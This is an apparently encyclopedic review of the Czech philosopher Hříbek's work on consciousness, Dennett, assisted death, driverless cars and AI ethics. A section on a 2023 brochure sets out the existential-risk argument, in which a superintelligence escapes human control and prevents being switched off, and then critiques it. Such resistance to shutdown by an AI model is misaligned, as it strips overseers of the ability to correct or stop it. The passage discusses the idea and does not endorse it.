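Hříbek argues in his book that Russellian monism is no real alternative, because each version is a form of dualism, materialism or idealism. Mihálik objects that for neutral monism, which takes the basic properties to be neither mental nor physical, this conclusion follows trivially from Hříbek's definitions. If "physical" just means "non-mental", nothing can be neutral. He also denies that neutral monism is idealism, since Russell believed in a world outside our minds, and Sam Coleman's "panqualityism" holds that the basic qualities of the universe remain unexperienced until a higher-order thought is directed at them.

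Hříbek replies that idealism, as he defines it, requires only that a description of the world's phenomenal properties be complete, not that minds exist. He quotes Chalmers, who also counts this kind of view as idealism. This answers the point about Russell's external world, but not the complaint about the definition or the point about Coleman, who distinguishes his basic qualities from phenomenal properties.

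In the book, Hříbek classifies panpsychism as dualism, whose main difficulty is that a non-physical property seems to have nothing left to cause. Mihálik replies, following Chalmers, that on this view phenomenal properties are themselves the causes, because they are what attracts and repels. Hříbek finds it hard to imagine how phenomenal properties could gain causal power by being everywhere, when in our own experience they seem to have none. This answer is weak because Mihálik derives their power from their role in matter, not from how widespread they are, and because Hříbek's own causal argument starts from the premise that phenomenal events have physical effects.

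Hříbek also calls the dispute marginal. If the notion of a phenomenal property is empty, there is no hard problem and no reason to revise physics to solve it. That would be enough to answer Mihálik, but only if the argument of the sixth chapter succeeds.

### Polák and Marvan on what remains to be explained

Michal Polák and Tomáš Marvan attack that argument in two separate articles. They had written *Vědomí a jeho teorie* ("Consciousness and Its Theories", 2015) together, and both hope to reduce phenomenal consciousness to something physical.

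In *Je to o fenomenálním charakteru* ("It Is About Phenomenal Character"), Polák gives up the idea that anything has all four features of traditional qualia but wants to keep one of them, intrinsicness. He means by this that every experience is some subject's experience, which he considers trivially true. Hříbek replies that "intrinsic" means "not relational", and that science could not study a property with no relations to anything else. This reply meets the objection. Polák's weaker sense of the word is harmless, but digestion is also always someone's digestion, so being intrinsic in this sense does not tell us what phenomenal character is.

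Polák's other objection is stronger. He argues that the lack of a good definition does not show that the thing does not exist. Dennett's coffee tasters may be unable to say whether their experience or their standards have changed, but each sip still tastes of something to them. Otherwise they would have to tell a rubbery flavour from aniseed without consciously experiencing either. Hříbek could say that the tasters perceive, compare and judge flavours, and that tasting involves nothing more, but his reply mostly repeats that nobody has given the notion any content, which is the step Polák disputes.

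Marvan offers such content in *Explanandum teorie vědomí* ("The Explanandum of the Theory of Consciousness"), borrowing Eric Schwitzgebel's "innocent" definition, which works by example. Sensations, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams are phenomenally conscious, while growth hormone secretion, long-term intentions and reactions to masked images in a laboratory are not. Anyone who sees what the first group has in common knows what a theory of consciousness should explain, whatever else they believe about it. Marvan argues that Dennett and Hříbek accept the same thing but call it "experience".

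Hříbek concedes that the everyday practice of describing experiences by what they are like is legitimate, and that his book undervalued it. He still denies that special qualitative properties determine what experiences are like. He thinks that claim is a philosophical theory, which Marvan has improperly included in the definition. This is a good distinction, but the concession gives Marvan much of what he wanted. Both can now point to the same examples and disagree about how to explain them.

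Marvan also suspects Dennett's followers of a sleight of hand, in which they first agree that pains exist, then say that pains are more like judgements than sensations, and finally treat the judgements as mistaken. He asks whether judgements are part of an experience or replace it. Hříbek agrees that Dennett is unclear here, and attributes this to Dennett's lack of interest in metaphysics. Hříbek also postpones the related question of "illusionism", Keith Frankish's name for the view that phenomenal properties are an illusion. He summarises his view by saying that phenomenal character is illusory but experience itself is not, which leaves Marvan without an explanation of what a pain is once its phenomenal character is gone.

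### Dach on the definition of the physical and on Dennett

Polák and Marvan find Hříbek too close to Dennett, while Dach, in *Hříbek a residua tradiční filosofie mysli* ("Hříbek and Residua of Traditional Philosophy of Mind"), thinks he is not close enough. She begins with his definition of a physical property as a non-mental one, which would make divisibility by three physical. The definition also rules out the identity theory, the view that mental properties are physical, although Hříbek says elsewhere that Dennett identifies conscious states with brain states.

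Hříbek answers that he had explicitly set numbers aside, and that the definition belongs to the standard debate, which he describes in the early chapters and leaves behind at the end. The first answer is sufficient, but the second is not, because the identity theory also belongs to the standard debate. In his summary, Hříbek defines materialism as the thesis that phenomenal properties are physical. If phenomenal properties are mental and physical properties are non-mental, this thesis contradicts itself. Dach points to a remedy in Papineau, who calls a property physical if we can identify it without using mental concepts, so that a brain state can be physical and still be a pain.

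Second, Dach argues that Hříbek misreads Dennett. According to the book, Dennett reduces consciousness to intentional content, and this reduction fails because content depends on the surroundings and so cannot be found in the brain. Dach asks why a materialist should not say that the mind is the brain together with its surroundings. She adds that for Dennett even the surroundings do not settle what a state is about. If someone ships the American drinks machine to Panama to sell drinks there, we have reason to say that it registers Panamanian coins. If a thief dumps it on a Panamanian rubbish heap and a passer-by tries a coin, we may prefer to say that it mistakes the coin for a quarter. We ascribe beliefs because this helps us predict behaviour, and Dach thinks the practice no more needs a place in physics than hammers or the stones otters use to open shells.

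Hříbek replies that she makes Dennett sound too much like Richard Rorty, who wanted to drop the traditional problems altogether. Dennett himself called his project "a reductionist thesis of sorts". Hříbek also finds a conflict in Dennett's views. In an answer to Jackson, Dennett agreed that two organisms that behave identically must also be psychologically identical. Hříbek takes this to be internalism, which does not fit Dennett's remarks elsewhere that content depends on the environment.

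The quotations show that Hříbek's reading has a basis in Dennett's texts. But he also says that Dach does not dispute that reduction is internalist, although she had asked why it must be. His 2008 book contains the start of an answer, because in it he rejected functional roles that extend into the environment and called global supervenience trivial. In 2017, however, he adopts global supervenience as the best account within the standard debate of how mind and matter are related, which makes Dach's proposal harder to dismiss.

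### Dennett in Prague

Dennett visited Prague in late October 2017 at the invitation of Hříbek's department. *O vědomí, náboženství a svobodě vůle* ("On Consciousness, Religion and Free Will"; Dennett, Hill and Hříbek 2018) is a conversation from the visit. James Hill and Hříbek each asked about half of the questions, and Hříbek translated the text. The text does not show who asked which question, but several concern subjects Hříbek had already written about, including animal consciousness and Dawkins's atheism.

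One question was whether Dennett denies that consciousness exists. Dennett said he had been answering this charge all his life, and compared consciousness to stage magic. Many people use "real magic" to mean something no conjuror can do, and they think anyone who explains the tricks has left out the real thing. On animals, he said that a wolf may have a simpler version of our picture of our own minds. An animal that could look back on what it had done and adjust its plans would have a kind of consciousness, but he knew of no moment in evolution when consciousness suddenly appeared.

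The interviewers also asked which of life's problems philosophers should take up. Dennett named punishment and how much good we ought to do now that mobile phones let us help strangers at any moment.

### Mach, Dennett and Searle

Hříbek returned to Russellian monism in "Mach and Panqualityism" (2019), a chapter on the Moravian-born physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach. Mach held that the world consists of elements such as colours, sounds and pressures, which belong to physics or to psychology depending on which of their relations we study. According to Hříbek's account on PhilPeople, early readers took Mach for a phenomenalist, someone who thinks the world is made up of sensations, and phenomenalism went out of favour in the 1950s. Later philosophers praised his naturalism but saw no value in his metaphysics, until the search for an alternative to dualism and materialism revived interest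 in his metaphysical views.

The chapter compares Mach's monism with Coleman's panqualityism, which Hříbek had left unanswered in his reply to Mihálik. The comparison matters because if colours can exist without being experienced, a world made of them need not be mental, and Mach need not be an idealist.

Hříbek later wrote two obituaries, including one of Dennett with the English title *He was thinking* (2024). In it he argues that Dennett used cognitive science and evolutionary biology in a unique attempt to reconcile what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the "manifest image" and the "scientific image". The manifest image is the world of colours, sounds and people making choices, and the scientific image is the world of neurons and particles. Hříbek had already maintained in the 2017 book that Dennett did not want to sacrifice the manifest image to the scientific one.

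Hříbek (2025), in *Americký Husserl?* ("An American Husserl?"), is similarly favourable to Searle, who had accused Dennett of denying consciousness. He stresses that Searle's work on language, mind and society is unusually systematic, has been important for Czech philosophers, and closely parallels phenomenology, the tradition Edmund Husserl founded. Husserl took intentionality to be the mark of everything mental, and Searle built his theories of language and social institutions on it. Moural (2026), in *Zemřel John Searle* ("John Searle Has Died"), also calls Searle a great philosopher but is more guarded about his standing. He notes that many academic philosophers regard Searle as a shallow populariser, while linguists use his theories as a standard tool.

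## Ethics, technology and AI, 2011 to 2026

Hříbek worked on medical ethics before he turned to the ethics of technology. By 2011 he was answering critics of physician-assisted suicide, in which a doctor supplies a lethal drug and the patient takes it. His 2021 book *Obrana asistované smrti* ("A Defence of Assisted Death") also defends euthanasia, in which the doctor ends the patient's life at the patient's request.

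In *Etika pro budoucnost* ("Ethics for the Future"), an article in the Academy's magazine, Černoch and Matušková (2018) quote Hříbek as saying that hardly anyone dies naturally any more, and that doctors probably influence the time of death more often than we like to admit. He leaned towards legalising euthanasia but thought the Czech Republic was not ready, because it lacked the palliative care available in Belgium and the Netherlands. He wanted patients to be able to choose between spending their last days practically unconscious on high doses of opioids and taking a drug that would shorten that time.

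### The defence of assisted death

Vojtěch Šimek examined the 2021 book at length in the journal Reflexe and quotes Hříbek's reason for writing it. Hříbek was struck that, in a secular country, almost everyone writing on the subject was a religious author with very conservative views.

If a doctor can benefit patients by granting their request for a shorter life, then death cannot always be bad for the person who dies. Hříbek begins with Epicurus, who argued that death cannot harm us because we no longer exist once we are dead. He then adopts Thomas Nagel's "deprivation" theory, on which death is bad only because it takes away good things we would otherwise have had. On this view, death is a loss if the extra time would have contained good things, but a benefit if it would have contained only suffering.

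Hříbek also has to show that choosing death can be reasonable. Following the American philosopher Shelly Kagan, he compares life to a container that has no value apart from the goods we fill it with, such as friendship, love and knowledge. On this view, it is reasonable to shorten a life that promises very little good, or more bad than good. Some critics accept this but say that nobody can know when that point has come, since someone may discover a cure. Hříbek answers with Kagan's example of a game show with two doors. The first door leads to a week of torture, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a wonderful week's holiday instead. The second leads to a week of dreamless sleep. Hříbek says it would be irrational to choose the first door for the sake of the holiday. He adds that this makes choosing death reasonable, not obligatory.

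The example makes the choice look easier than it is. A cure might give a patient many more years, so even a small chance of one could be worth more than a good week on holiday. The argument is strongest for patients who will die soon whatever happens.

Šimek thinks that everything depends on the premise that the dead do not exist, and that Hříbek repeats it without properly defending it. Hříbek does mention one reason to doubt that we are immaterial souls, namely that it is hard to see how anyone could tell one soul from another. Šimek asks whether a thing must be identifiable to exist. His objection is fair, since the book sets out to answer religious authors, many of whom would reject the premise.

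He also objects that nobody can know that non-existence is better than suffering, because nobody has experienced non-existence and it is not a state at all. The deprivation theory offers an answer, since it compares a shorter life with a longer one that contains more suffering, and we can do that without knowing what it is like to be dead.

Šimek then argues that suicide can never be reasonable:

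1. An irreversible act can be reasonable only if the person can be certain about its intended and foreseeable consequences.
2. People who kill themselves cannot be certain that they will cease to exist.
3. Therefore suicide cannot be reasonable.

The first premise is too strong. A patient who refuses a ventilator also does something irreversible without knowing what follows death, and few people would call every such refusal unreasonable. Šimek supports his case with a Pascal-style argument that those who wrongly expect an afterlife risk only a little more suffering, while those who wrongly expect none put their afterlife at risk. The argument works only if ending one's life would make the afterlife worse, and uncertainty alone gives no reason to think so.

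Šimek is more convincing about the German philosopher Robert Spaemann, whom Hříbek accuses of a brutal form of masochism. Hříbek defines masochism as the view that suffering is good regardless of what it leads to. In the passage Hříbek quotes, Spaemann finds meaning in suffering because it can turn a person towards God. As Šimek points out, that meaning depends on what suffering leads to, so Spaemann's view is not masochism by Hříbek's definition.

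### The Karel Čapek Center and CETE-P

Hříbek's work on technology has centred on the Karel Čapek Center, which he founded with the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann, the philosopher David Černý and others. The directors of three Academy institutes (Philosophy, State and Law, and Computer Science) and the dean of Charles University's Faculty of Science signed the founding agreement on 12 October 2018. Čapek made the word "robot" famous with his play *R.U.R.* (1920). According to Černoch and Matušková, the founders wanted to honour him although they did not share his scepticism about new technology. The founders said that moral thinking and the law were lagging behind science, and planned to study driverless cars, military systems, genetic modification, robot carers and the use of stem cells.

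Centrum Karla Čapka's *Etická pravidla regulace AI* ("Ethical Rules for the Regulation of AI") is a policy document without named authors, so it cannot be taken as a statement of Hříbek's own views. It recommends regulating AI mainly by general principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy, and suggests that weighing consequences will be useful in special cases such as driverless cars.

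Hříbek has since moved from the Department of Analytic Philosophy to head the Department of Applied Philosophy and Ethics. At CETE-P he leads the work package on research excellence. He and Černý have also discussed human enhancement, immortality, sex robots and cyber-soldiers on a podcast of the magazine Reflex.

### The interview with Susan Schneider

In June 2019 Hříbek interviewed Susan Schneider, an American philosopher who writes about AI and the mind. In *O futuristické technice, vědomí a metafyzice* ("On Futuristic Technology, Consciousness and Metaphysics"), Schneider and Hříbek (2020) discuss whether a human mind could move into a machine.

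Schneider had proposed a "chip test" in her book *Artificial You* (2019), in which surgeons gradually replace a patient's brain with silicon chips while the patient reports on his experience. As Hříbek summarises her view, if the patient said that he had lost part of his visual field, this would show that consciousness cannot be transferred from organic to inorganic material. Schneider adds that if no such loss occurs, we at least know that this kind of chip can support consciousness. To find out whether a whole machine is conscious, we would also have to examine how its chips are put together.

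Neither result would be that conclusive. A gap in the patient's vision might show only that the surgeons had used a bad chip. A chip that did everything the old neurons did would lead to the same reports, so anyone who thinks zombies are possible could say that the experience had disappeared without the patient saying so. Hříbek does not raise this objection, and it should trouble him less than most, given his doubts about phenomenal properties.

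His own main claim in the interview was that personal identity is a different kind of problem. If someone made a replica of a person, we could not test whether it was the same person or someone else. We would have only philosophical arguments, such as those of Derek Parfit. Schneider agreed, and said that she had not made this comparison herself. A test would fail because a perfect replica would remember the original's childhood and claim to be the original, whether or not it was the same person.

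The 2019 claim also bears on the book on assisted death. Šimek notes that Hříbek dismisses the soul but mentions the hope that technology may one day move our personality into a replacement brain. If the claim is right, no observation could show that the patient had survived the move.

Elsewhere in the interview, Hříbek often asks questions or reports other people's views. He brings up the American philosopher Alex Rosenberg's answer to Searle's "Chinese room". Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese but has a manual that tells him how to reply to the characters he receives. To people outside he seems to know the language, though he understands none of it. Searle concludes that a computer, which also only manipulates symbols, has no understanding either. Rosenberg accepts that there is no meaning in the computer, but he counts this against the idea of meaning, and against the idea of mind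 too if minds need meaning. Hříbek asks Schneider whether she takes meaning for granted, as she does consciousness. He does not endorse Rosenberg's answer, though it is close to his own suspicion that our talk about representation is incoherent.

At the end he asks where the danger of futuristic technology lies. He says that Schneider seems to look for it in the technology itself, for example when people hope to live longer by merging with AI but in fact kill themselves. Many other experts, he says, think the danger comes from the powerful private companies that own and use the technology. He does not say that he shares this view, but he presses it by asking whether Marxists and critical theorists might have something to say about it. Schneider replies that she raises such concerns when she talks to the media but does not regard them as part of her original research.

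### Driverless cars

In 2022 Oxford University Press published *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics: The Trolley Problem and Beyond*, which Hříbek edited with Černý and the American philosopher Ryan Jenkins. The book began at the Center, which also planned an international conference on the subject for June 2019.

The trolley problem goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the usual version, a runaway tram is heading for five workers, and a bystander can switch it to another track, where it will kill one. Most people say they would switch it. In a later version, the only way to stop the tram is to push a heavy man off a bridge onto the track. Most people say they would not, although this too would kill one person to save five. One explanation is that turning a switch is not wrong in itself, whereas pushing the man is killing an innocent person.

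A driverless car that cannot avoid a crash may seem to be in the bystander's position. Suppose an old woman and a child step into the road from opposite sides, and the car can miss only one of them. Černý points out that a human driver would only react, while the car carries out a decision, so it makes sense to ask whether the decision is right.

The book treats the trolley problem as an imperfect model for driverless cars. Unlike the bystander, who knows exactly who will die and chooses only once, a car has to work with probabilities, and its program applies to every similar case. Many people would spare a child, but Černý notes that a rule to do so would systematically discriminate by age. Wiedermann adds that such accidents are extremely rare.

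In the 2018 magazine article, the journalists asked Hříbek which way a driverless car should move if the road narrows and there is a motorcyclist on each side, only one of them wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive a collision, but the other is breaking the rules. Hříbek replied that this situation might never arise, because driverless cars would probably have their own corridors, and motorcyclists and people who enjoy driving would use other roads. He compared this with the exclusion of horse-drawn carts from motorways. His answer is a useful reminder that we can change the roads as well as the cars, but it is less helpful for pedestrians, who will still have to cross the street, and for the years when driverless cars share the roads with other traffic.

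### Should we be afraid of AI?

Hříbek is one of eleven authors of Centrum Karla Čapka's *Máme se bát umělé inteligence?* ("Should We Be Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?", 2023), a brochure for the general public. The list of authors gives his fields as the philosophy of consciousness and AI, but doesn't say who wrote which part. The brochure sets out the case for regarding AI as a threat to humanity's existence:

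1. One day we will create general AI, which can solve the same range of problems as a human being.
2. We will give it the task of improving itself.
3. Superintelligence, which exceeds human abilities in every respect, will probably follow soon afterwards.
4. It will go on improving itself.
5. The resulting machines will be beyond human understanding and control.

Even without hating us, such a machine might pursue its goals with no regard for us, much as people pay little attention to ants. It might also stop us from switching it off, because that would interfere with its task.

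The authors considered these fears exaggerated. They thought general AI was a long way off, and described GPT-4 as a huge Chinese room that had written its own manual by learning statistical relations between words. In their view, it had no mental states and did not understand what it said. They expected future systems to combine several narrow abilities, and worried that speculation about superintelligence would distract people from existing problems, including biased data, decisions that nobody can explain and job losses.

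The judgement about distance dates from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. The appeal to the Chinese room has a more basic weakness, because the argument for existential risk requires a machine that achieves its goals very effectively, not one that understands Chinese. By the brochure's own account, a superintelligence need not have human self-awareness, so a lack of understanding would not make it safe.

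The Chinese room argument also fits poorly with Hříbek's earlier defence of Dennett. If Dennett is right to judge beliefs by behaviour, inspecting the manual does not settle whether GPT-4 understands anything. Hříbek co-wrote the brochure, so he may have accepted the passage without fully agreeing with it.

The authors conclude that the real problem is human passivity and misuse. They want people to learn enough about AI to use it sensibly and to know its limits. They say that critics of the EU's draft AI Act were often right, and that even a good legal definition of AI is hard to write. Their diagnosis resembles the view Hříbek reported to Schneider, since both attribute the danger to people rather than machines. But the experts he mentioned to Schneider blamed powerful companies, while the brochure mostly describes what "we" have failed to do, which makes it easy to overlook that some people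 have far more control over AI than others.

### AI as a moral guide

Hříbek makes a more hopeful proposal in his chapter for *Proč se nebát umělé inteligence?*, a collection of essays for general readers. CETE-P's *Why Not to Be Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) describes the collection as an attempt to dispel both exaggerated expectations and artificial fears. A shorter version of the chapter appeared in the Czech edition of *WIRED*. In it, according to CETE-P, he argues that AI could give us moral guidance, making us less selfish and more attentive to other people's interests, even those of the unborn.

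The unborn, presumably meaning future generations, are a good test of this idea. They cannot vote, complain or offer anything in return, so selfish people have little reason to consider them. A guide that kept reminding us of their interests might correct this neglect. It would still depend on some view of how much we owe them compared with people alive today, and philosophers disagree about that.

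Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, explain how such advisers might work. People often act badly because they lack information, their feelings bias them, or they are too weak-willed to do what they know is right. For example, someone may give to a local charity that moves them when the money would do more good elsewhere. An artificial adviser could collect the relevant facts, point out the bias and suggest new ways of looking at the question.

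The danger is "moral deskilling". People who let a machine make their moral decisions might get worse at making them, just as drivers who always follow satellite navigation get worse at finding their own way. Landes and colleagues argue that the moral loss would be more serious, because moral skill is valuable in itself. Obedience also wouldn't make anyone less selfish, because people who merely follow advice keep the same motives and will return to their old behaviour when the adviser is gone.

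This general objection was not addressed to Hříbek, but it bears directly on his aim of overcoming selfishness. He could reply that future people benefit from a cleaner world whatever our motives for leaving it to them. But he would then be defending AI as a way of getting better results, and giving up the claim that it helps us become less selfish.

A better reply uses the distinction Landes and colleagues draw between deference and inspiration. You defer to me if you take my word that it is raining, but not if I point to the window and you see the rain for yourself. They recommend "Socratic" advisers, which ask questions and leave the conclusion to the user. Such a guide could ask what a decision would mean for people born a century from now, and users would practise their moral judgement by answering. But it would be less reliable at changing what people do, because they could consider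 the question and still put themselves first.

Hříbek's closing question to Schneider also applies to his own proposal. A company that owned a widely used moral guide could influence what millions of people think they owe to others, and its interests might differ from those of the unborn.
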